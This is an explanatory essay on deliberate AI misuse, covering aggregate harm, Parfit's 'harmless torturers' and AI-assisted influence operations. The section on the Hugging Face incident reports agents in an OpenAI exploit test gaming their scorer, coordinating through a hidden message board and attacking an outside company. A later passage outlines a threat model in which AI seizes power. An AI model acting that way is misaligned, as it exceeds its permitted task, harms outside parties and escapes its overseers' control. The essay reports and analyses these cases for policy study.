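# Deliberate misuse of AI for disinformation, coordinated attack and malicious model design

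## What counts as deliberate misuse, and where the middle of the range lies

Deliberate misuse of AI is the use of an AI system by a person or group who intends harm or deception, or knowingly accepts it. It includes covert propaganda, fraud, breaking into computer networks, and building models designed to do damage. In one recent case, suspected members of the ShinyHunters extortion group broke into a software company and used that access to take data belonging to roughly 200 of its customer organisations. AI agents did nearly all of the work, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The group used Claude, an AI system made by Anthropic.

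Stealing one organisation's records is a familiar crime, but in this case a single intrusion reached 200 organisations with very little human labour. People use "misuse" loosely, so a case like this is hard to classify without defining some basic terms.

### The basic terms

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of text how to continue a piece of writing, which lets it answer questions, draft letters or write code. It stores what it has learned in a huge set of numbers called parameters, or weights. An agent is an AI model set up to carry out a task over many steps with tools, such as a browser or a command line. It can log in to a database and copy it for a thief, rather than just explain how the database works, as a chatbot would.

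A provider is the company or group that makes a model and offers access to it. Many providers keep their strongest models on their own computers, so every request goes through their systems and they can apply safeguards. Safeguards are everything a provider does to prevent misuse: training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring use, and banning accounts.

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it without the provider's supervision, which makes filters and bans hard to enforce. Users of early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, could switch off its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code, as Anderljung and Hazell noted in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023). The International AI Safety Report 2026, a survey of the evidence for policymakers, also describes misuse as harder to prevent and trace with open-weight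 models, according to a summary by the policy institute IISD.

### An actor, an intention, a system and a harm

Anderljung and Hazell define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetence. This definition is slightly too narrow, because knowingly accepting the harm must also count. A firm that sells spyware may want only its fee, but Anthropic reasonably includes commercial spyware vendors among its threat actors, meaning the people, groups or states that run misuse operations. The definition also needs to cover deception separately, because a propagandist may sincerely believe that the audience will be better off for having been fooled.

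Misuse does not require actual harm. Someone who uses a model to try to defraud a thousand people has misused it even if no one is fooled, much as attempted fraud is still a crime.

People argue most about which outcomes are harmful. Anderljung and Hazell concede that the answer depends on values, which makes misuse a political concept, and they keep to cases that large parts of society would condemn. This works well for toxins but less well for surveillance, which the government doing it will call policing, or for aggressive political persuasion. Providers also have their own interests in how harm is defined. Anthropic sorts its cases into seven harm areas, including cyber operations, biological misuse, weapons development and distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's answers. Distillation hurts Anthropic first, so its place on the same list as weapons is at least open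 to doubt.

Two other kinds of harm border on misuse. In an accident, nobody intends the harm, though somebody may well have been careless. Structural harm comes from ordinary use by many people with no ill will. For years most discussion distinguished only misuse and accident, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) added structure as a third category in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. The article's abstract, carried by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), gives the example of AI unsettling nuclear deterrence, which could leave two nuclear powers less secure even if nobody misused anything and no system failed. According to the law blog Inside Privacy, the International AI Safety Report similarly divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, with effects on the labour market as a standard example of a systemic risk.

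Some writers define misuse much more broadly. The systematic review *Emerging threats in AI* (2026) lists nine domains of "AI misuse", including biased algorithms, reliability failures and environmental damage. Its definition covers wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, which the narrower definition treats as accidents unless the police knew that the match was bad and went ahead. The choice of definition changes the numbers considerably. Under the label of misuse statistics, the review charts a rise from 441 incidents worldwide in 2019 to 7,979 in 2024, but it counts AI-related incidents of every sort, so the rise doesn't show how fast deliberate misuse has grown.

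### From one image to mass casualties

Deliberate misuse ranges from small harms to catastrophic ones. At the small end, a single exchange can give someone everything they need to hurt another person, such as a sexual image of a real person made without their consent. Tools for this are often free, anonymous and easy to use, according to a summary of the International AI Safety Report by ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

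The other end of the range includes the loss of human control over AI systems and weapons that could kill very large numbers of people. Loss of control fits awkwardly here because it may involve no malicious person, and the International AI Safety Report classifies it as a malfunction. It is the most severe outcome in the range, and a malicious actor could conceivably cause it, but most of the worry about it concerns accidents.

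The middle of the range covers harm that becomes significant only with many messages, targets or users. Examples include propaganda from hundreds of fake accounts, industrial-scale fraud, and break-ins that spread from one company to its customers. Much of this is aggregate harm, which arises from a pattern of many uses and can't be identified from any single use.

This is a working division without sharp boundaries. It combines severity, or how bad the harm is for the people it reaches, with breadth, or how many uses, targets or people are involved, although the two can vary independently. One request for help with a toxin is narrow and potentially very severe, though someone would still have to obtain the ingredients and make the toxin before it could cause harm. Ten thousand misleading comments about a local tax are broad misuse, but each comment is trivial on its own.

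A case can also move along the range as its scale or targets change. Anderljung and Hazell reported in 2023 that OpenAI charged $0.002 for about 750 words from its GPT-3.5 Turbo model. At that price, ten thousand fraudulent emails of 150 words, each written for its recipient, would have cost about four dollars. One such email is a nuisance or a small theft, but repeating the request in a loop produces a campaign that reaches many more people, and the harm is also more severe if they work at hospitals or power companies. Image abuse can spread in the same way once someone builds a service that makes abusive images for any customer who uploads a photograph.

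### Agents that nobody instructed

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. To find out what the models could do, OpenAI ran them with weaker safeguards than its public products have. Some of the tasks may have had no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

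Agents stuck on those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had intended them to work in isolation, but they found a shared software store where they could leave each other messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The three investigators, from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents could already produce the flags by illegitimate means, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got them, and they hoped to find clues on Hugging Face. The break-in gained them nothing, because OpenAI's scorer made no such check.

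The case involved an AI system and a clear harm, but no human who wanted that harm. OpenAI itself wrote of "dangerous actions that no human directed". The remaining question is whether the company knowingly accepted the harm. In late May, one of its teams noticed some forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the board or understand what the communication meant. If that is right, the company was careless at most, but Wijk and colleagues did not set out to verify OpenAI's account.

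A threat actor, in the sense that matters for deliberate misuse, is a person, group or state with purposes of their own whom others can deter, ban or prosecute. The Hugging Face break-in therefore counts as an accident, although the word poorly describes 700 agents attacking a company for days. A broader definition could treat the agents as the actors, since their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task and unethical, and went ahead. The AI Risk Repository at MIT would allow this, because it records what kind of entity caused a harm separately from whether the harm was intentional, as *Emerging threats in AI* explains. If an employee had ordered the attack, it would have been misuse, even though every technical step could have been the same. The incident is therefore still evidence of what a group of agents can do when somebody gives the order.

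### Advertisements with a named sponsor

Spending on AI-generated ads in the 2026 US midterm elections was more than 3,000 times the 2024 level, and Republican-affiliated groups accounted for 90% of the ads, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), which cites the journalism institute Poynter.

In *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks election advertising, listed 164 AI ads as of early September, with spending of just under $80 million. There was no AI disclaimer on 69% of the ads or on 78% of the spending. By 11 October the list had grown to 220 ads and more than $137 million, compared with less than $50,000 in the whole 2024 cycle, according to Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026). Greenwood's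 *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reports that only 27% of the 220 carried a disclaimer. The true share is probably even lower, because the researchers found ads partly by searching for disclaimers and would be more likely to miss unlabelled ads that look real.

Those figures don't measure misuse. No federal rule requires a label, and only 30 states require some form of disclaimer, so a missing label is often lawful. Most of the sponsors also didn't hide who they were. An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway opinion while concealing who is behind it or that it is coordinated, so a group that posts an ad on its own profile is not running one. PolitiFact reports that Citizens for Sanity posted an ad on its own profile in the Texas Senate race.

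An ad can name its real sponsor and still contain faked footage. One ad from the Texas Republican Ken Paxton showed an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving a monologue on God and gender that the real Talarico never gave. The crayon suggests caricature, but the speech is harder to excuse. It counts as deliberate misuse if the ad's makers expected viewers to believe Talarico said those words, or did not mind if they did. Greenwood cites a survey in which 95% of likely voters called it unacceptable to make a video of an opponent saying something the opponent never said. Many other uses are innocent, such as an AI-generated handshake in place of stock footage. Each ad therefore has to be judged separately, and the spending total includes both misuse and innocent uses.

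Travis Ridout, one of the project's directors, told Rogelberg he also worries that voters will conclude "I don't know what to believe anymore" and stop believing anything. That could happen even if most of the ads were harmless, and to that extent the effect is structural.

### The same code for two people

A security researcher hired to test a company's defences and a criminal planning to extort that company may both ask a model for a program that probes a server for a known flaw. Their requests can be identical, and so can the code they receive. Only the criminal is misusing the model, so misuse cannot be a property of the output, and a filter that checks only one request and its reply cannot distinguish the two people.

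A provider that refuses both also turns away the researcher, who may be the one who gets the flaw fixed. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff: a restriction may reduce legitimate use more than misuse. They accept restrictions on what AI can do, or on who can use it, when other measures fall short, the potential harm is high, and the restriction can target misuse specifically. The last condition is hard to meet for code that probes servers, because defenders need the same code.

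Their paper also discusses checking who the customer is, as banks do, which helps up to a point. One attacker in Anthropic's cases claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two of the companies they had broken into and extorted. If that is true, the attacker was both a researcher and a criminal to the same companies, and might have passed a credentials check. Attackers in the ShinyHunters cases also stole access keys for AI services from their victims, and one used a stolen key to run further attacks for about three weeks. A check on that account would have identified the victim as its owner. Better evidence of intent came from whose systems the code went on to touch and whether their owners had agreed to it, which no single request would have shown.

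## How many small uses add up to one large harm

Aggregate harm comes from a pattern of many uses, so a moderator who knows everything about one fake comment still can't tell whether anything serious is going on. The moderator would also need to know how many similar comments there are, who posted them and where they ended up.

In political theory, Kahn's *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization* (2023) calls a harm aggregative when it results from many separate acts that nobody intentionally coordinated. The harm is *essentially* aggregative if the outcome is worse than all the wrongful harm in the individual acts added together. Her examples include climate change and gentrification. For deliberate misuse, the definition has to be widened to include coordinated acts, because a propagandist with 500 accounts coordinates them carefully and the pattern still can't be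 seen in any single post.

Small uses can add up to a large harm through at least five mechanisms: summation, saturation, composition, false independence and interaction. One campaign can involve several of them, but it helps to distinguish them because a defence that works well against one may do little against another.

### Small losses and full queues

In the simplest case, the large harm is the sum of many small losses. Suppose somebody uses a language model to write and send five million scam messages, which cost recipients an average of 20 cents each. The total loss is $1 million.

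The same average loss of 20 cents can be distributed in different ways. Every recipient might lose 20 cents to a bogus charge, which hardly anyone would report. More plausibly, almost everyone deletes the message and one person in 10,000 loses $2,000. The total is still $1 million, but the police now have 500 ordinary frauds to investigate. Neither case is essentially aggregative by Kahn's test, because the total is exactly the sum of the individual losses. Both still count as aggregate harm in the wider sense, because no one can tell from a single message how many others went out.

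Saturation occurs when the volume of uses exceeds what a defence or an institution can handle. Suppose a platform's reviewers can clear 10,000 reported items a day. If 9,000 arrive each day, there is no backlog. A 22% rise, to 11,000, adds 1,000 items to the backlog every day for as long as arrivals stay at that level. After 30 days, 30,000 items are waiting, and a new report sits for three days before anyone looks at it. If arrivals then drop back to 9,000, the reviewers need another 30 days to catch up, because they can clear only 1,000 items of the backlog a day.

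A filter that stops a tenth of the scam messages saves a tenth of the money, about $100,000. A filter that stops a tenth of the 11,000 items reduces arrivals to 9,900, so no backlog forms. The same mediocre filter therefore helps only a little against summation but prevents the harm entirely in this case of saturation. However, a threat actor who finds a nearly full queue needs very little extra volume to do damage.

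A full queue damages the institution first, and only later the people who depend on it. Anthropic's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* (2025) lists effects like these, on communities, institutions and shared systems, separately from physical, psychological and economic harm.

### Harmless parts, false crowds and knock-on effects

In composition, harmless parts combine into a harmful whole. Kahn imagines people releasing three chemicals into a lake. Each is harmless alone, but together they react to form a gas that kills six people. A rough counterpart for AI would be one request to translate a letter, another to lay out a login page and a third to sort a staff directory by department. These are routine office tasks, but together they could also form part of a campaign to steal passwords. Harm of this kind may take as few as three requests.

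False independence means that one operator poses as many unrelated people. An operator who posts 500 comments under 500 names may be expressing a legitimate opinion, and every comment may be accurate. But the comments mislead readers about how many people hold that opinion, and readers tend to treat agreement among strangers as evidence.

Interaction means that one harm makes another worse. Suppose reports of scam accounts go into the overloaded queue described above, and an account that reviewers would have closed on the day of the report stays open for three more days. If its owner sends a million messages a day and victims lose an average of 20 cents per message, the delay costs them another $600,000. Neither the flood of reports nor the scam would have caused this extra loss alone.

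### One click, two patterns

Many advertisers pay a website each time a visitor clicks on an ad. A click farm generates clicks without any interested visitors, so the advertisers pay for nothing. Click farms became relevant to AI providers when models learned to operate a computer, which Anthropic's Claude has been able to do for customers since October 2024. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, points out that a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website might be testing the site's interface or running a click farm.

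A single click by a website tester is identical to one by a click farm. A tester would typically click a button on a site they are building, check that the right page opens and move on to the next button. A click farm would return to the same ads for hours, perhaps from many accounts, with no interest in what opens. Only the pattern of clicks separates them, and it isn't conclusive, because a company may have good reasons to run an automated test thousands of times overnight. An investigator would also want to know who owns the site and who gets paid for the clicks.

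Safeguards that judge one exchange at a time are poor at detecting harm that builds up across many exchanges. They typically give each exchange a harm score and then combine the scores into a measure for each user. If an ordinary click scores zero, the total for ten thousand clicks is also zero. Sumers and colleagues therefore had a model summarise individual exchanges and then summarise the summaries, so that a human reviewer could see the overall pattern.

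In click fraud, each click costs an advertiser a little money, and the losses add up. The clicks also falsely appear independent, because one operator poses as thousands of curious customers. Sumers and colleagues used click fraud mainly to illustrate what could go wrong. Apart from the activity of known testers, the most harmful behaviour they had seen was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

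### The harmless torturers

In all of these examples, somebody could reply that their own contribution was too small to matter. The philosopher Derek Parfit takes up an extreme version of this reply in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He begins with the "Bad Old Days", when each of a thousand torturers had one victim. Each torturer turned a switch a thousand times. No single turn made a noticeable difference, but by the end the victim was in severe pain.

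The torturers then change their method, so that each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. Every victim still gets a thousand turns and suffers as much as before, but each torturer can truthfully say that he made nobody's pain perceptibly worse.

Parfit thought it absurd to conclude that these "Harmless Torturers" do nothing wrong, and he considered two explanations of why they act wrongly. The first is that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice, so each torturer inflicts a tiny but real harm on a thousand people, and these harms add up to as much suffering as before. The second is that each torturer knowingly belongs to a group that together causes great suffering, which makes his act wrong even if it harms no one.

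Parfit separated the two explanations by imagining a day when only one torturer turns up. The victims are already in pain from natural causes, about as much as after 500 turns of the switch, and he presses his button. If imperceptible harms are real, he is doing just what he does on any other day, but if only membership of a harmful group counts, he does nothing wrong, because there is no group. Parfit was inclined to condemn him but knew many people who weren't, so he based his case on what groups do together, which was less controversial.

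Parfit later changed his mind. In *Reasons and Persons* he had called it a mistake to ignore the effects of what people do together, but in *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft, he wrote that "the mistake was mine" (Parfit, 1988). He now thought it was enough to consider the effects of single acts, because deciding who belongs to a harmful group already requires asking whose acts have real effects. He did allow that thinking about the group may help people take dispersed harm seriously.

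The draft also compares what Parfit called Glover Pairs, after the philosopher Jonathan Glover. Each pair consists of two ways of causing the same total harm to each victim. Suppose 500 scammers each take $2,000 from a different person, or they each take $4 from every one of those 500 people. Either way, every victim loses $2,000. Parfit held that the two are equally wrong, although a person willing to do concentrated harm may have a worse character.

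This doesn't settle the earlier comparison between five million people losing 20 cents and 500 people losing $2,000, because the harm in that comparison is distributed differently. Most people would much rather be one of the five million. McMahan (2021), in *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*, considers the related question of what people may do to stop someone from inflicting small harms. According to the chapter's abstract, a person who would do a tiny harm to each of very many people seems morally liable to be killed in some cases. If so, enough tiny harms can together be very serious.

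### Replies to Parfit

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argues that the harmless torturers are impossible. A victim asked "are you in pain?" at every setting from 0 to 1,000 would answer no at 0 and yes at 1,000. If no setting felt any different from the one before, the answer could never change. At least one turn of the switch must therefore make a perceptible difference, even if the victim might miss it when comparing only those two settings.

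Kagan thinks that many real cases have triggers, where only the act that reaches a threshold causes the harm. In his example, a butcher orders chickens in crates of 25, so 24 purchases change nothing and the 25th sets off a new order. A shopper who doesn't know the count has roughly a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to suffer, so the expected harm of each purchase is one chicken's suffering. More generally, if *n* acts together cause a harm *B* and a smaller benefit *g*, each act has an expected harm of *B/n* and an expected benefit of *g/n*. Each act's expected harm is therefore greater than its expected benefit, even though most of the acts make no difference.

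This argument carries over fairly well to saturation. Someone who adds an item to a queue without knowing how full it is has to count the chance that the reviewers won't get to everything. The argument works less well when the sender knows how full the queue is. If reviewers can handle 10,000 items a day and receive only 4,000, one more is almost certainly harmless. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) describes Budolfson's similar point that buffers in supply chains can make a shopper confident that one purchase is nowhere near a trigger. Kagan accepts that his argument wouldn't condemn a purchase if the shopper somehow knew it would trigger nothing.

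Other philosophers look for a reason to contribute that doesn't depend on making a difference. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, discusses a case in which 10,000 people can each pour a pint of water into a cart for 10,000 thirsty men. Each pint gives each man about one extra drop. The philosopher Chris Kutz would say that people have a reason to pour because by pouring they would intentionally do their part in a shared project. Nefsky replies that if a pint is useless to the project, it is hard to see how pouring it counts as doing one's part, and that if expressing support is enough, people could hold up a banner instead of giving their water.

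Nefsky holds that an act can help to bring about an outcome without making the difference. Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, argues that this account fails by her own standards. Philosophers also still dispute whether there can be cases in which no single contribution triggers the outcome. *Difference‐Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy* defends the view that some cases have no sharp cutoff, and that there may be no fact of the matter about whether one contribution plays any causal role.

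These arguments concern whether and why each participant acts wrongly. None of them gives a reason to doubt that the victims suffer, so the notion of aggregate harm doesn't depend on which argument is right. Deliberate misuse is also easier to judge than Parfit's case in one respect, because a scammer lies in every message, which is wrong however small the loss. Parfit made a similar point in 1988, when he suggested replacing the torturers in his example with careless polluters because there are other reasons to blame torturers.

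### Is the pattern only evidence?

A sceptic could accept that many small uses add up to a large harm and still doubt that aggregate harm is a distinct kind of harm. The scammer planned to defraud people from the start, so anyone who could read the plan would know what was wrong before the first message went out. On this view, the wrong lies entirely in the scammer's intention, and counting messages is only how outsiders discover it.

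When one person plans the harm, it is usually easy to tell who is responsible, even if others contributed to it. Kahn describes a terrorist who blows up a lecture hall. The administrator who assigned the room and the lecturer who sent the students in were also part of the cause, but the terrorist is clearly the one responsible. So is someone who combines a translated letter, a login page and a staff directory to steal passwords. Responsibility is also clear when several people plan together. Parfit considers two gunmen who shoot the same person at the same moment, when either shot would have killed. If they agreed on it beforehand, each acted wrongly by agreeing, because the agreement made it likely that the other would shoot.

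The same plan can do different amounts of damage depending on what else is happening. Two people with equally bad intentions could each flood a review queue with 2,000 items on a day when reviewers can clear 10,000. If 7,000 other items arrive that day, the reviewers clear everything. If 9,000 arrive, they end the day with a backlog of 1,000.

The objection fails when the actors are unconnected. Suppose 200 small-time fraudsters use the same AI model to write fake reviews, and each submits 55 a day to the same reviewers, who can check 10,000. The fraudsters submit 11,000 in total, so the backlog grows by 1,000 a day. Any one of them alone would barely occupy the reviewers. Each intends only a petty deception, and none knows about the others or wants a backlog.

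Dividing the backlog among the 200 fraudsters is also surprisingly hard. An equal share would be five items each, but if one fraudster stopped, the daily backlog would fall by 55, from 1,000 to 945. Adding up those 55s makes it appear that the fraudsters caused a backlog of 11,000, eleven times the real one. Under Parfit's 1984 account, the people responsible for a joint harm are the smallest group whose restraint would have prevented it. Here that group has 19 people, but any 19 of the 200 would qualify, so the account doesn't identify specific people. Parfit noticed that the rule needs more work when there is no single smallest group.

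The sceptic might answer that the fault still lies with the fraudsters. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) makes a similar claim about a different case, in which everyone else is certain to cause a collective harm whatever one well-meaning person does. The sceptic seems right about blame, since each fraudster is to blame for 55 fake reviews. But this leaves most of the damage unexplained, because the genuine reports that nobody reads in time are a separate harm from the fake reviews.

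Kahn discusses a close parallel, in which people hunt a species to extinction for pleasure. Each killing is wrong in itself, but much of the harm appears only when the killings are combined, and it is unclear who is responsible for all of it. She sets such cases aside from her main puzzle about what individuals owe, because telling hunters to stop is not difficult, although fraudsters told the same thing are unlikely to listen. For such harms in general, Kahn prefers relying on a government, or another body with authority over all the contributors, to relying on individual restraint. In the fake-review case, the obvious candidates are the platform and the model's provider, since each can see more than one fraudster at a time.

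### When harms feed on each other

In the earlier example, a full queue let a scam last longer on one platform, over a few days. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) applies the same idea to whole societies. A polycrisis is a set of crises that make each other worse, and Bales argues that AI could plausibly cause one bad enough to destroy humanity's long-term potential.

His argument has three steps. First, AI will cause several distinct harms, including disinformation, cyberattacks, easier access to weapons, accidents, unemployment and concentrated wealth. Second, these harms will interact and do much more damage together than they would separately. Third, the combined damage will be large enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent dictatorship.

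Bales's argument depends mainly on its middle step, which is that some harms weaken a society's ability to deal with any problem at all. Disinformation can leave people unable to agree on what is happening. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest that weakens the state, while the rich are protected from the consequences and have less reason to act. Repeated attacks can saturate a country's capacity to respond by using up money, staff and attention, as Covid did in the United Kingdom, where the health system had little spare capacity at the peaks. Bales also mentions a direct link between two of the harms, which is that people alienated by inequality may be more susceptible to disinformation.

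Some of these effects could form a loop. Disinformation might make a society function less well and so raise unemployment, which might alienate more people and make them easier to deceive. Whether such a loop ends in disaster depends on how quickly the effect fades with each round. If every round adds half as much harm as the one before, the total never exceeds twice the harm of the first round. If the rounds don't shrink, the harm keeps growing. Bales notes that the worrying loops are those that fade slowly or not at all, but he has no estimate of which kind AI would produce.

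From there he describes three routes to catastrophe. A few people, companies or states could gain extreme and lasting power. Societies could gradually hand most decisions to AI systems that serve narrow interests or optimize for poor measures of human welfare. Or AI systems could seize power more easily from a society already in crisis.

Bales claims only that each step in his argument is plausible enough to deserve more study, and a conclusion that depends on several plausible steps can still be unlikely. He deliberately sets aside the benefits of AI, including the chance that it helps defenders more than attackers. He also concedes that harms can offset each other. For example, a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other damage. Considering only the interactions that make things worse is a reasonable way to map a worst case, but it can't show how likely that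 case is.

The evidence for the separate harms is uneven too. Bales acknowledges that disinformation campaigns have plausibly had little effect on election results so far, which weakens one of the most important steps in his argument. His paper, finished in February 2025, is now too cautious about cyberattacks. He called language models' abilities in this area rudimentary, but in the ShinyHunters case that Anthropic reported in 2026, AI agents did nearly all the work of the theft.

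The middle step is easiest to believe on a small scale, where one can count what is in the queue and work out how much harm the delay does. Nobody has a comparable measure of a society's capacity to cope, so it is hard to say how close any country is to the point where another wave of disinformation or round of attacks would do much more damage than the last.

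## How influence operations use AI, and how far they reach

Disinformation is one of the harms on Bales's list. Influence operations have to publish their material, so investigators can look for the posts, count their views and check whether anyone outside the operation repeated them. Anthropic described nine such operations in its September 2026 report, and OpenAI published at least nine more cases that year. Between them, the operators used AI at every stage, from the first plan to the final report for a boss or client. Most of the content Anthropic found drew little or no response from real people.

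### Planning and personas

An influence operation begins with a goal, an audience and a funder. People working in or for three Iranian state propaganda institutions used Claude to write doctrine manuals, design a system of false identities and compile databases of targets. Anthropic thought this work would otherwise have taken a fully staffed office. An Istanbul technology company used Claude to build a platform for election manipulation in Malaysia. Part of the platform used census and electoral data to profile voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies.

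In these cases, people used AI for paperwork and programming but chose the aims themselves. Someone in Kenya also used Claude this way, to write posts praising a minister for stopping an electricity price rise. The operator had already decided on the message and wanted the model mainly to produce many posts that sounded natural.

A refusal at this stage may not stop an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked in October 2025 for a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, soon to be Japan's prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without the model's help.

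Operators also need personas, invented people with names, faces and life stories. A French advertising agency, which Anthropic names as LKM Company, ran about 70 websites that posed as independent newsrooms and credited their articles to invented journalists. More than 250 fake commenting accounts on X, many with AI-generated profile photos, promoted the sites. The Malaysian platform managed about a thousand fake X accounts, and each had to pass for an ordinary user for a while before it joined a campaign.

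The most intrusive persona was a copy of a real activist. A group that Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition movement, had an AI agent read about 8,400 of his Telegram posts and then hold live political conversations as him. As far as Anthropic knows, his contacts didn't realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account. They already knew him, so the operators didn't have to build an audience for the persona.

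### Production

The labour saving is easiest to see in production. One person in the Gaibandha District of Bangladesh used a program that prompted Claude to write fake news in fixed batches of 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 image descriptions. The operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts and produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories. Further steps turned the text into audio and video and scheduled the uploads. The stories promoted the Awami League, which lost power in 2024, to rural supporters with limited literacy, and the operator wrote that no one knew the news was fake.

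Before language models, influence operations took far more people. At its height during the 2016 US election, Russia's Internet Research Agency had 400 people producing almost 1,000 pieces of content a week, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. That is two or three pieces per person per week, although many of the staff probably spent their time running accounts and groups.

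Large operations still employ many people. The ChatGPT user in the Takaichi case drafted a report claiming that 300 operators in one Chinese province worked on influence operations. Individual staff and contractors at Russian state media outlets used Claude as a sub-editor, in newsrooms that already had human editors. Anthropic judged that this let one person produce much more than they could have alone, but did not quantify the increase.

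### One propaganda site before and after AI

A provider usually sees an operator only while the operator is using its model, so it has little to compare the output with. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, found a site that began using AI partway through its life. DC Weekly posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian influence operation. Until September 2023 its operators copied articles from other sites, mostly the hyperpartisan Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and replaced the original site's name with their own. From 20 September they used an OpenAI model to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media, adding a political slant. They revealed their use of the model by publishing some of its notes, including one that an article "favors Republicans and Trump".

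Wack and colleagues collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the change, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in the busier part of the earlier period. They used the busier part as the baseline because the site had slowed down for two months just before the change, and comparing with those months would have exaggerated the increase.

They also measured the range of topics. A statistical model estimated how much of each article belonged to each of 28 topics, and the researchers then calculated the article's entropy:

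H = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the share of topic *i*. An article about a single topic scores zero, and the score rises as an article mixes more topics more evenly. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, so the typical article became more mixed. That doesn't necessarily mean the site became more varied, because a site with one article on each of the 28 topics would be very varied and still average zero. The wider choice of sources is more direct evidence that the site broadened its coverage.

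To test whether quality had fallen, the researchers surveyed 880 American adults about 20 of the site's articles on the war in Ukraine, ten from each period. Respondents read an article and rated their agreement with its main claim from 1 to 5. Articles from both periods raised agreement well above the baseline. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Readers found the site about equally credible in both periods.

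So the operators seem to have produced more articles without an obvious loss of quality. But the older articles were mostly other outlets' work, so the survey compares AI rewrites with copied partisan journalism and provides little evidence of how well the operators could write for themselves. A non-significant difference between two sets of ten articles also doesn't prove that the sets are equally persuasive. And as in many persuasion experiments, people answered straight after reading, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted.

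A more basic weakness of a before-and-after design is that it can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes at about the same time. The operators switched sources that September, and they may also have hired staff or received more money. They may have spent the two slow months building the new system, or somebody may have been reorganising the whole operation. On 7 October, Hamas attacked Israel, which gave news sites more to publish. Wack and colleagues found that coverage of guns and crime rose even after they controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine, but they acknowledge that other internal changes could have caused the higher output. A similar site that didn't use AI over the same months would have been a useful comparison.

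### Hiding the source and finding an audience

DC Weekly became known for carefully crafted false stories. One claimed that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media. Wack and colleagues think the copied and rewritten news on the site served mainly to make it look like a real newspaper. This tactic is source laundering, in which operators pass a claim through outlets that conceal where it came from.

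AI makes some kinds of information laundering very quick. The Malaysian platform's operators ran a site, Malaysia Pulse, that republished articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets with the attribution removed. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used Claude to write articles that appeared on several connected channels, so a single claim seemed to have several independent sources. In another Russian state-media case, Claude marked some claims as unverified, and the operator told it to drop the warnings and present everything as confirmed.

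Influence operations can also gain credibility by borrowing the reputations of real experts, which takes hardly any AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel that promoted a "sovereignty index" favourable to Russia. Investigators checked 36 articles on its website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One paper on migration carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science. The operators in Russia used ChatGPT mostly for promotional social media posts and logos. The institute also listed at least three current and former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. None of them had heard of the institute, according to the think tank's *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*.

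By chance, OpenAI got something close to an experiment on how distribution affects reach. A ChatGPT user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, generated seven tweets with one prompt. Investigators found six of them on six different X accounts. The most viewed tweet had over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least viewed had 57 on an account with 827. Since the same model wrote all the tweets in one batch, the difference probably has much more to do with the accounts than with the text. Follower numbers may not explain all of it, because the larger account also got three or four times as many views per follower.

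Operators who start without an audience often fail to build one. The people behind the Takaichi campaign reported that platforms took down almost 200 of their social media accounts in the first few days. OpenAI found one YouTube channel where no video had more than four views, and the most popular meme it found had 108.

### Selling influence and reporting results

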